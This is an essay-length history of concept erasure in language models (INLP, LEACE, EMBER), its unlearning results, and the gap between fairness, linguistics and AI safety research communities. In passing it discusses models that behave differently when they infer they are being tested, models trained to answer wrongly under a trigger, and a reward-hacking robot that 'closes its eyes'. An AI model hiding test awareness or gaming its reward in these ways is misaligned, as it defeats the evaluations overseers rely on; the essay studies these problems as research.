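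The two results may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also gave a clue to the purpose of the test. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, though, a direction for "this is a test" may be the wrong one to suppress. The behaviour would depend on the purpose the model infers for the test, which could vary between scenarios and would be much harder to capture in one direction. In that case, finding no change after erasing test awareness would be falsely reassuring.

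### Knowledge that comes back

Some safety researchers want to remove knowledge from a model altogether, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. They also call this concept erasure, but they judge it by different standards. The edit has to be permanent, so it changes the model's weights instead of its activations. Afterwards, the model should do no better than chance on questions about the subject, and further training should not restore the knowledge. Most methods fail to meet this last requirement.

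Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that existing methods edited too little of the model. Most of them change the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer researchers most associate with recalling facts. But a language model begins with a table that gives each token (a word or word fragment) a vector. This table is much like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues edited in 2016, and the paper cites both their work and INLP as earlier work on editing embeddings. Its method, EMBER, edits the table in three steps.

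1. Collect 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones from Wikipedia, and write the vector e of each token in them as a sum of shared features, e = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + error. Each z is a direction in the embedding space, and each y says how much of it the token contains. Only 1% of the tokens may have a nonzero y for any one feature.
2. Select the features that are much stronger in tokens found only in the concept sentences than in tokens found only in the neutral ones, and have a language model check that the remaining tokens fit the concept.
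3. For tokens found only in the concept sentences, subtract δyz for each selected feature. With δ = 1 this removes exactly the estimated amount, but a larger δ often worked better.

In an invented example with two numbers per token, the feature for Harry Potter is z = (1, 0), "Hogwarts" is (3, 0.5) and "Harry" is (1, 2). Removing each token's component along z leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, 2), which erases most of the "Hogwarts" vector but little of the "Harry" vector. After the real edit, the smaller of the study's two models could still describe Prince Harry but did not recognise Harry Potter.

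The team tried to erase 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They combined EMBER with existing methods. One of these, RMU, trains the model so that its activations on text about the concept move towards random vectors. Another, CRISP, trains it to suppress sparse features that are active on such text. To test whether the knowledge would return, the team then fine-tuned each edited model on a few paragraphs about the concept. These are the average percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice questions with four options, so chance is 25%:

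| Edit | Gemma: after erasure | Gemma: after retraining | Llama: after erasure | Llama: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | – | 84.4 | – |
| RMU | 43.4 | 56 | 22.8 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9 | 47 | 22.2 | 47 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 55 | 36.9 | 76 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 42 | 26.9 | 52 |

RMU's results on Llama show why the retraining test is needed. The edited model scored at chance with or without EMBER, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the two edits equally good. After retraining, the model edited with RMU alone answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for the model edited with both RMU and EMBER. RMU alone had mostly made the knowledge inaccessible rather than removing it. Adding EMBER made the knowledge harder to restore, but 47% is still well above chance.

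The most durable combination paired EMBER with a method that finds features in the MLP layers and projects them out of the weights. On Llama, it left accuracy at 29.1%, and retraining raised it by only 6 points. Suslik and colleagues think methods that locate and directly edit knowledge may be harder to reverse than those that fine-tune a model to hide it.

The direction of the edit matters as well as the choice of tokens. EMBER alone reduced Llama's accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%. Random noise of matching size, added to the same tokens with its strength tuned separately, reduced it only to 76.9%.

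Results were more mixed on open-ended questions. Adding EMBER to CRISP on Gemma raised accuracy on the erased concept from 2.1% to 10.1%, but it also raised accuracy on related subjects, such as other fantasy novels when the concept was Harry Potter, from 41.9% to 69.1%. CRISP's very low score on the erased concept had come partly from damaging the model's knowledge of related subjects.

EMBER also does some damage. It changed at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama, about 0.14% of the vocabulary, and the harm was greatest for tokens that belong mainly to the concept. After the team erased Valentine's Day, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. The edit applies only to English tokens, so the same knowledge may be available in another language. In models that use one table for both reading and writing tokens, such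 as Gemma, the team edited only the copy used for reading, so someone with access to the weights could restore it from the unedited copy.

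## Why safety researchers took up erasure late

Erasure reached safety research slightly less than seven years after the 2016 debiasing paper. On 3 November 2022, seven months before *LEACE*, Fabien Roger published *A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* on LessWrong. The post describes an attempt to erase gender from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

Roger trained a linear classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations from halfway through GPT-2, and projected out the direction it used. This is one round of INLP. A new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and GPT-2's output barely changed. R-LACE also removed one direction, but it reduced accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes produced "she" where "he" would have fitted better. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.6. Roger saw the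 same pattern for left-wing versus right-wing politics, and later found a satisfying explanation in the Mean Projection paper.

Amnesic probing reached safety research a few months later, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). Most of the team worked at EleutherAI or at FAR AI, another safety organisation. The tuned lens estimates what a language model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. To check that the lens relies on the same information as the model, the researchers searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's predictions most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model itself. At one layer of a Pythia model, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

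Belrose and colleagues describe amnesic probing as a search for the direction whose removal does the most damage, whereas Elazar and colleagues had started from a labelled concept such as part of speech. Belrose and colleagues borrowed the idea of measuring how much a model uses something by deleting it.

| Method | Public since | Early safety use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out a concept direction | July 2016 | Roger, November 2022 | 6 years 4 months |
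| INLP | April 2020 | Roger (one round), November 2022 | 2 years 7 months |
| Amnesic probing | 2020 | Belrose and colleagues, March 2023 | Nearly 3 years |
| R-LACE | 2022 | Roger, November 2022 | Less than a year |
| LEACE | June 2023 | Search for a truth direction at EleutherAI, spring 2023 | None |

Older uses may exist in blog posts or unpublished experiments, which are easy to miss. For comparison, members of the INLP team built amnesic probing on their own method within the same year.

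### A safety agenda that included erasure

Lack of access does not explain these gaps. Ravfogel and colleagues released the code for INLP and suggested in their paper that it could be used to make neural networks easier to interpret. Safety researchers had also proposed a form of erasure themselves in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a month before the debiasing paper appeared.

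The paper is a research agenda on accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend. It sets out five problems and illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot. One is reward hacking, in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The paper suggests ten possible defences, including "adversarial blinding", which uses adversarial training to keep an agent from representing some part of its environment. An agent with no information about how its reward is produced would find it hard to plan how to cheat. Amodei and colleagues cite a 2014 paper on the kind of adversarial training that Ganin and Lempitsky used for images and that Edwards and Storkey adapted for fairness.

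The proposal was more ambitious than INLP or LEACE in one respect, because ideally the agent would have no information, linear or otherwise, about the hidden variable. One weakness is that a robot could close its eyes by chance, receive a reward and repeat the action without ever representing where the reward came from.

Amodei and colleagues write that they strongly support work on fairness, but they chose a different subject. Near the end, they list fairness and transparency (the study of what complicated models are doing) among several related problems that they expect to have "fruitful intersection" with their own. Both of the main reasons for erasing concepts, fairness and interpretability, were therefore outside the five problems.

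The agenda also focused mainly on agents that learn from rewards and act with growing autonomy. Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems that only make recommendations to people "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". Researchers had developed erasure for such systems, including search engines and occupation classifiers.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the agenda a landmark, and the later work it describes has the same emphasis. One example is AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments, including one where an agent has to reach its destination without changing its surroundings irreversibly. Another is inverse reward design, in which an agent treats its reward function as an incomplete description of what people want. Neither project requires examining the vectors inside a language model.

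According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues extended "safety" to include questions of monitoring. In summer 2023, trainees whom Hendrycks mentored in an alignment programme wrote *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*. They compared ways of finding concept directions in language models and proposed judging them by how well they work for classification, steering and removing knowledge. This sequence fits the idea that safety researchers took up erasure once their agenda had broadened, though one training project is weak evidence.

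Small signs also suggest that safety researchers did not follow the relevant work in computational linguistics. When Shauli Ravfogel, first author of the INLP and R-LACE papers, commented on Roger's post, another reader welcomed the contribution and guessed from the age of the account that Ravfogel came from outside the forum's usual circle.

The credit for a related technique points the same way. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) traced gender bias through GPT-2, using occupations from the list that Bolukbasi and colleagues had compiled. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is

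13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To find out which parts of the network produce this effect, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the sentence but gave selected neurons the values they would have had for "man". If the ratio rises, some of the effect passes through those neurons.

They did the same with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between words, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them.

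Alignment researchers call this kind of swap activation patching. In a later post for the auditing organisation SaferAI, Fabien Roger credited the method to a 2022 paper from Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, although Vig and colleagues had swapped internal values in the same way two years earlier. This single citation is weak evidence that alignment researchers learned about such methods mainly from one another.

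### When models had something to erase

Safety researchers may also have been right to wait. A concept is worth erasing only if the model represents it and uses it, and early models may have had no concept of deception or of being tested.

Simpler concepts turned up in language models sooner. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), three OpenAI researchers spent a month training a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text, usually one character. One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units.

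The network also used this unit when generating text. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at 1, the network wrote mostly positive reviews ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it wrote mostly negative ones. By April 2017, researchers at a company with a safety programme had shown by intervening that a language model both represented sentiment and used it.

GPT-2 met the same condition for gender in 2019. In the pronoun test, Vig and colleagues measured a total effect of 0.25 even in a version with 117 million parameters, compared with 0.07 in an untrained network. The effect was 1.05 in the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

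Truthfulness is harder to date. Belrose and colleagues gave several models example questions with wrong answers, then asked a new question of the same kind. In two GPT-Neo models from 2021 and one BLOOM model from 2022, the accuracy of the lens's predictions peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The models seem to have carried some information about the right answer that did not reach their output. But this shows only that the information was readable partway through. Finding out whether the models used it would have required removing or changing it.

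Roger's later post comes closer to such a test. It looks for a direction d that carries a concept from one prompt to another. Suppose two prompts, A and B, differ only in the concept, and produce activations v_A and v_B at some layer. The edit gives B's activation the component along d that A has:

v′ = v_B + (v_A·d − v_B·d)d

If d carries all the information about the concept that the model uses, the model should now respond to B as it would to A. Roger used gradient descent to find the direction that made the two responses most similar.

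For gender, this worked about equally well in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a 2021 model with four times as many parameters. Roger then tried something closer to truthfulness. The prompts contained five statements that were either obviously true or obviously false, such as a right or wrong capital for France, and the model had to complete a sixth. The method worked somewhat in GPT-J and less well in GPT-2. This suggests the larger model had a clearer representation of "this text contains false statements" and used it. But Roger warned that the direction might instead reflect some pattern in the wrong words.

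If these results are a fair guide, safety researchers could not have learned much from erasing truthfulness before about 2021. The date is probably later for deception and test awareness. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues had to train models to give wrong answers reliably. The studies of test awareness described earlier date from 2026, but models may have had the ability before researchers measured it.

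Safety researchers could still have practised on simpler concepts, as some did later, and they didn't need to wait for a better model to do so. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used gender as a stand-in for human approval. One of their models, Pythia-70M, is smaller than the smallest standard GPT-2, and the biographies they used had been public since 2019.

### Too many directions at too many layers

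A safety researcher who tried INLP in 2020 might well have given up on it. In Roger's experiment, a single round had almost no effect. Many rounds remove much other information and still may not remove the target concept completely. In the *LEACE* team's repeat of amnesic probing, a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than a constant guess after 20 rounds.

Nobody could have given the researcher much better advice at the time. According to Ravfogel's comment on Roger's post, R-LACE started as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, which failed because INLP is not optimal for classification.

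The damage matters most in concept scrubbing, where each layer gets its own edit. According to *LEACE*, applying INLP at several layers of a transformer turns its output into "gibberish". The published scrubbing results do not include INLP, so they do not measure how much damage it would do. Even SAL, which deletes far fewer directions than INLP, did much more damage than LEACE.

LEACE also took less computation. Roger reported that R-LACE usually took a few hours to find a direction in GPT-J. On BERT's vectors, LEACE was about 100 times faster than R-LACE. It needs only averages and covariances, which a computer can update as it reads the text, without storing the activations for a large sample. *LEACE* suggested that this might make it possible to train a network while keeping a concept out of its activations. Two years later, concept ablation fine-tuning put a similar idea into practice.

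Still, better methods cannot explain why safety researchers started using erasure, because Roger's post and the tuned lens both came before LEACE. EleutherAI then led the work on LEACE, so the better method was partly a result of safety researchers' interest.

Researchers also didn't need new mathematics to run a useful experiment. Mean Projection only applies the 2016 formula to a different direction, so anyone could have tried it then. In an update to the later post, Roger reports that removing the difference between class averages still worked reasonably well on a harder dataset where the gradient-descent method did much worse.

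Some delay in adopting a better method is normal even within one field. In 2025, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues were still urging users of amnesic probing to replace INLP, and most of those users were presumably language researchers with no connection to AI safety.

### Three experiments that were possible by 2020

To judge whether models and methods held safety researchers back, it helps to ask what they could have done with the tools they had. The results of such work can only be guessed, and a good experiment is easier to see in hindsight.

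Researchers could first have tried erasure in 2017, by removing sentiment from OpenAI's review model. Radford and colleagues had fixed the model's sentiment unit at an extreme value to control the tone of the text it generated. Researchers could instead have held the unit at its average value, so that it carried no information about the review in progress. They could then have checked whether the model still kept a consistent tone from one sentence to the next, and whether a new classifier could predict sentiment from the other 4,095 units. Holding randomly chosen units at their average values would have served as a control.

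The published figures are not enough to determine what deleting the sentiment unit would have done. The other units could still contain substantial information about sentiment, even though using all the units raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. If one of them were an exact copy of the sentiment unit, adding it to a classifier would not improve accuracy, and deleting the original would not reduce accuracy because the copy would remain.

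If the reviews had kept their tone, the result would have shown, three years before INLP, that removing a direction sometimes fails to erase a concept even when researchers can steer the model along that direction. The sentiment work also had personal links to AI safety research. Ilya Sutskever, who helped discover the sentiment unit, had given detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before. *Concrete Problems* also lists OpenAI connections for two of its authors.

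By spring 2020, researchers could also have added erasure to the GPT-2 tests of Vig and colleagues. They could have calculated the average difference between activations for sentences about men and sentences about women, removed that direction from the vector for "nurse" at each layer in turn, and measured the ratio of "he" to "she" each time. If the bias depends on the direction at a given layer, removing it there should move the ratio from 0.14 towards its value for a neutral word such as "person". Removing random directions would again have been the control.

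Comparing this direction with the one a classifier finds might have revealed the problem that puzzled Roger in 2022, and might have led someone to Mean Projection sooner. Safety researchers who hoped to monitor or edit a model's internal states would have had good reason to know about that problem.

The experiment closest to a safety problem would have used the biographies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses "scalable oversight", the difficulty of training a system when the true goal takes too much time or money to check often. For example, a cleaning robot might learn to hide the mess from a user who only glances at the room. Researchers could have imitated this with BERT by training an occupation classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, as Marks and colleagues did later, so that the labels fit gender and occupation equally well.

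They would then have needed a gender direction from other data, such as the difference between the average representations of male and female physicians, and the same difference for other occupations in which both sexes are common. After projecting these directions out and retraining the classifier, they could have tested it on equal numbers of men and women in both jobs. Success would have shown that erasure can stop a classifier from relying on the wrong feature, even when the training labels fit that feature as well as the right one. If the classifier had still sorted people by gender, they would have learned that erasure had left clues to gender behind.

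With these experiments as practice, safety researchers might have learned about poor directions, missing controls and incomplete erasure before they had models in which the answers mattered more. None of the experiments would have established much about deception, which is much harder to label than gender or sentiment.

### How much of the delay each explanation covers

The explanation depends on the concept. For deception and test awareness, there may have been hardly any delay, because researchers cannot erase a concept that a model does not have. For truthfulness, the limits of the models can explain the delay until about 2021. Roger's experiment with false statements followed soon after, so the other explanations can account for only a short delay.

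Inadequate methods explain part of the delay, mainly because there was no practical way to erase a concept at every layer until June 2023. They may also have held back earlier work, but this is hard to detect. If someone at a safety organisation tried INLP in 2020, saw either no effect or a broken model, and moved on, they probably would not have published the result.

For simple concepts, safety researchers' lack of attention to erasure has to explain most of the delay. Researchers could study sentiment in a language model from April 2017, more than five years before Roger's post. Gender in GPT-2 is the clearer example, because the model, the data and an erasure method were all public by April 2020, about two and a half years before the post. Roger's experiment needed little else apart from R-LACE.

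Inattention in this sense was not necessarily a mistake. In 2016 it was reasonable to expect that the most dangerous systems would be agents trained by reinforcement learning, and there may have been few safety researchers available to study anything else. People concerned about catastrophic accidents also had much less reason to look inside GPT-2 than inside its successors, so the models available at the time may also explain part of the two-and-a-half-year delay.

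## How separate fairness and alignment research are

The obvious explanation for why safety researchers paid little attention to a method best known for reducing bias is that they work apart from fairness researchers. Two studies have tried to measure how separate the fields are, one by looking at who writes papers together and the other by comparing the papers' topics. A third work describes a different gap, between two groups that were both trying to understand language models.

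### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "interpretability", and 102 ethics terms, such as "gender bias" and "debiasing". They then used a language model to check the title and abstract of each match and discard papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

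A paper counts as pure safety if it matches only safety terms, pure ethics if it matches only ethics terms, and mixed if it matches both. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Each author's label combines the scores of all their papers. The team then linked every pair of coauthors among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

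Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of the links join people on the same side. They also counted the steps between researchers, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Of all pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were shuffled at random across the same network.

The 83.1% is hard to interpret because 51% of these authors are mixed, while 27% are pure safety and 22% pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the figure as the share of collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one side, but a calculation restricted to pure authors would have given 100%. By their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would count towards both people's labels. If it matched only safety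 terms, the ethics author would no longer be pure, and if it matched only ethics terms, the safety author would no longer be pure.

The other published percentages suggest what the calculation did instead. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% lead to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. Call the number of links between the two sides 1. There must then be 0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics. The share of links that stay on one side is

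(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.83

This reproduces the 83.1% figure using only two groups of researchers, so the calculation probably assigned each author who had published on both fairness and alignment to the field they leaned towards. If so, 83.1% of links are between researchers who lean towards the same field, many of whom have published on both.

With two groups of these sizes, random links would stay within one group about 51% of the time, so 83.1% still looks like a strong separation. But the method itself produces part of that separation. If two people have each written two papers, one of them together, the joint paper supplies half the evidence for each person's label and pushes both labels the same way. The team tested for significance by shuffling the labels, which breaks this connection, so the test cannot measure how much of the separation comes from it. A fairer test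 would label each person using only the papers they wrote without the other. Roytburg and Miller released their code and data with the published version, so other researchers could try this.

Errors in the labels may have the opposite effect, since random errors would make the two sides look less separate than they are. In a trial on 225 papers, the ethics search terms matched 56% of the papers that did not belong to the ethics group. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the labels still came from the search terms.

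The figures for longer chains of co-authors show a much smaller gap. This is the share of pairs within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five and seven steps, an ethics researcher was more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the mixed pairs were only one point below the average of the two same-field columns, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ethics terms range from facial recognition to copyright, so the ethics researchers may have little in common with one another.

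Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the sides depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one side to the other. But they still lie on 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this is because a few prolific authors connect everybody. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share fell to zero, which they interpreted as a sign of fragility, but it also fell to zero in both control networks.

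The study is also an incomplete guide to the history of erasure. It starts in 2020, four years after the debiasing paper, and leaves out preprints and forum posts, so it would miss Fabien Roger's 2022 experiment. Co-authorship is also only one kind of contact, since anyone could download the INLP code without meeting the people who wrote it. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still have travelled between the groups.

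### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring ideas. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, and the safety papers come from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and other groups, and some individual researchers. One of the two then sorted all 3,550 papers by the risks they discuss and the remedies they propose.

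Some risks appear almost entirely in either the ethics papers or the safety papers. Only the ethics papers discuss at any length automated management at work, the unequal effects of environmental damage, or people who have no way to challenge an automated decision. The safety papers contain most of the discussion of outsiders tampering with an agent's reward signals, AI systems colluding with one another, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. The remedies also differ. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do, and the safety papers contain little on reducing bias.

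Ethics and safety researchers share other concerns, including poor benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, and models that nobody can interpret. But ethics researchers want explanations so that they can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Both groups study what models represent internally. Safety researchers use sparse autoencoders to find interpretable concepts, and some ethics researchers use related networks to study how representations encode bias.

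This overlap means both groups had a use for erasure. It also makes the lack of bias research on the safety side look less important, since a safety researcher could have wanted erasure for interpretability without caring about debiasing, its first application.

The abstracts have also become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more similar.

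However, their collection leaves out most of the papers that introduced erasure. Neither the 2016 debiasing paper nor INLP appeared at FAccT or AIES, so a safety researcher who had read every paper from both conferences would not have seen the original description of either method. Under this scheme, the best-known erasure methods belong either to safety, since *LEACE* came partly from EleutherAI, or to neither side.

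The study also distinguishes four ways the two communities deal with their disagreements. In "radical confrontation", each tries to discredit the other. In "disengagement", people avoid the disagreement, for example by saying they only do technical work. In "compartmentalized coexistence", they share conferences and committees but keep separate agendas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the fourth, "critical bridging", in which the communities discuss their disagreements openly while working together on shared problems.

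They warn that coexistence can lead one field to rediscover what the other already knows, without citing it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by tracing any method from one field to the other. Erasure fits the warning only loosely. Early safety users adopted it late, but they took existing methods and kept the existing names.

### Two groups studying language models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of how researchers came to study the insides of language models, gives better examples of rediscovery. It describes two communities. One grew out of computational linguistics, where researchers were analysing neural networks by 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018. INLP and amnesic probing belong to this tradition.

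The other community calls its work mechanistic interpretability, which originally meant reverse-engineering the computations inside a network. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, coined the term at OpenAI in 2020. He was studying image models and wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. The approach was new for images, but in 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where other people had been pursuing similar goals for years.

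Many of the researchers who followed came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, and worried that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many language researchers did not know that the new community existed.

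Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their survey of language models in 2021 or 2022. INLP and amnesic probing both date from 2020, so a newcomer relying on such a guide could easily have missed them.

The history of activation patching shows a similar problem. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, credited the method in a widely read guide to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. Roger, as mentioned in the previous section, credited it to a different 2022 paper. Vig and colleagues had used it in 2020 to study gender bias. That both Nanda and Roger, who belong to the same community, overlooked this work is stronger evidence of a blind spot than if only one of them had.

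By 2023, researchers from the older tradition were complaining publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the review of probing classifiers, objected that a paper about reading and controlling a model's representations left out about five years of earlier work, including better baselines. Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of INLP, commented that another work had already been "published in the past".

Saphra and Wiegreffe support their account with examples and social media posts but do not count how often such oversights occur. Both had already published in the older field, so they were not neutral observers. They assign papers to a community by the lead authors' backgrounds, which makes the division partly a matter of definition. Still, Nanda agreed that his community had made little effort to engage with specialised language-processing conferences.

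Some safety researchers made the same criticism. Stephen Casper, who posts as scasper, devoted one instalment of a 2023 series on interpretability to blind spots. One example was neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Safety researchers call this "polysemanticity" and explain it by "superposition", while an older literature studies much the same problem as "entanglement". Casper argued that the new vocabulary had caused confusion and redundant work, which was worse than a few missing citations.

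Readers disagreed about how much harm this does. Some replied that two groups often study the same problem under different names, and that working out an idea again can improve one's understanding of it. scasper agreed that reframing can be productive, but did not accept that it had been in these cases. One safety team said it had known about the related work, thought its own approach was importantly different, and forgotten to cite it.

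For INLP, this account fits better than a split between fairness and alignment. Computational linguists developed INLP, their paper discussed interpretability, and the safety researchers most likely to need it were reading other work. The account explains much less about the years before 2021, when mechanistic interpretability researchers were not yet studying language models. It also cannot explain why safety researchers ignored the 2016 paper, which appeared at a large machine-learning conference.

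The keyword study cannot help decide between the two accounts, because "interpretability" is one of its safety terms. It could therefore count both a linguist who searches BERT for nouns and an alignment researcher who searches for deception as safety researchers. Any gap between them would either not appear in the results or appear as distance within the safety group.

The two interpretability communities have since moved closer together. Language researchers increasingly describe their work as mechanistic, partly because mechanistic research interests students and funders. The BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel on the divide in 2023. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) mentions a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, organised for August 2025.

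### Reasons for keeping a distance

Each side has had reasons to avoid the other. Many ethics researchers think talk of human extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people AI systems are already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, says AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. It also calls the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate.

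Some on the engineering side complain that ethics research makes demands nobody can build into a model. A programmer cannot tell from a call for "justice" what to change. Roytburg and Miller call this complaint the scoping argument.

Neither argument is a reason to ignore erasure. Someone can reject the priorities of fairness researchers and still use their algebra, and a formula for removing a direction from a vector is specific enough for an engineer to implement. But people who dismiss a whole field are less likely to come across the parts they could use.

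Safety researchers have also kept away from universities in general, and most of the erasure methods came from academic computer science. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a field that trains, funds and publishes its own people. Speed is one motive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere.

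David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first answer is the most relevant to erasure, because researchers who think they already work with everyone worth talking to have little reason to look for useful methods at a linguistics conference.

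Academics also kept their distance from alignment research. Krueger says that until recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. So a linguist who had heard of the alignment community might still have seen no reason to explain INLP to it.

Several readers of Transformer objected to the article. One called most of the criticism a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit well beyond the original community. Another pointed out that most participants in MATS, a large programme for new safety researchers, publish at a main conference. A third considered insularity a drawback that comes with working quickly. These replies may be right about the field today, but the delay in using erasure ended in 2022, so a criticism that is a few years out of date could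 still apply to that period.

### What the safety papers cite

If separation had kept safety researchers ignorant of earlier work, one might expect their papers on erasure to leave it out. The ones discussed in earlier sections often name it:

| Safety work | Earlier erasure work that it names or uses |
|---|---|
| Roger's first post (2022) | R-LACE and, in a later update, Mean Projection |
| The tuned lens (2023) | Amnesic probing |
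| *LEACE* (2023) | INLP, R-LACE and amnesic probing |
| VINC-S, the search for a truth direction (2023) | LEACE |
| Karvonen and Marks (2025) | LEACE |
| Ying and colleagues (2026) | INLP |
| Suslik and colleagues (2026) | The 2016 debiasing paper and INLP |

The table records only positive findings, so a method missing from a row may still appear in that paper's references. Its sample is also biased, because papers that use erasure are the most likely to cite it. Citations cannot show how many safety researchers would have used the method if they had known about it.

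Within those limits, the table shows that safety researchers who used erasure usually knew where it came from. Most of the methods in the right-hand column come from computational linguistics.

A missing citation does not always mean that researchers were unaware of earlier work. Mallen and colleagues, who trained models to give wrong answers when the prompt mentions "Bob", do not discuss erasure in their related work section. Yet one of them, Nora Belrose, knew about erasure as the first author of *LEACE*. Their experiment was about reading what a model represents as true, so there was little reason to mention erasure.

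In the same paper, Mallen and colleagues also borrow from language processing in a less visible way. Bob's habit of judging contradictions by negative words comes from a 2018 study by Gururangan and colleagues, which found that the people who wrote a standard set of test sentences had left such clues in them.

In the paper that introduced SHIFT, Marks and colleagues cite the 2020 work by Vig and colleagues for the method they use to measure how much each part of a network matters. So some alignment researchers knew where activation patching had started, even though two prominent members of the community credited it to later papers.

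### People who crossed over

Ravfogel is the clearest example of someone who carried erasure from one community to another. After working on INLP and R-LACE, Ravfogel commented on Roger's post, wrote *LEACE* with Belrose, and later studied truthfulness with Ying and colleagues. The complaint about work that had been "published in the past" dates from the same year as *LEACE*, so criticising the newer community did not stop Ravfogel from working with safety researchers.

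Belinkov's case is similar. In 2023 Belinkov helped develop a method for erasing non-linear traces of gender and publicly criticised researchers for ignoring earlier work. A year later, Belinkov and Samuel Marks both worked on the SHIFT paper. Yanai Elazar, who worked on INLP and led the work on amnesic probing, helped write a 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety.

Tolga Bolukbasi, first author of the best-known fairness paper on word vectors, moved towards interpretability even earlier. Five years after that debiasing paper, and more than a year before Roger's post, Bolukbasi was first author of *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it for the finding that a single neuron can respond to several different concepts. Mechanistic researchers call this polysemanticity, and it is one of the central questions in their field.

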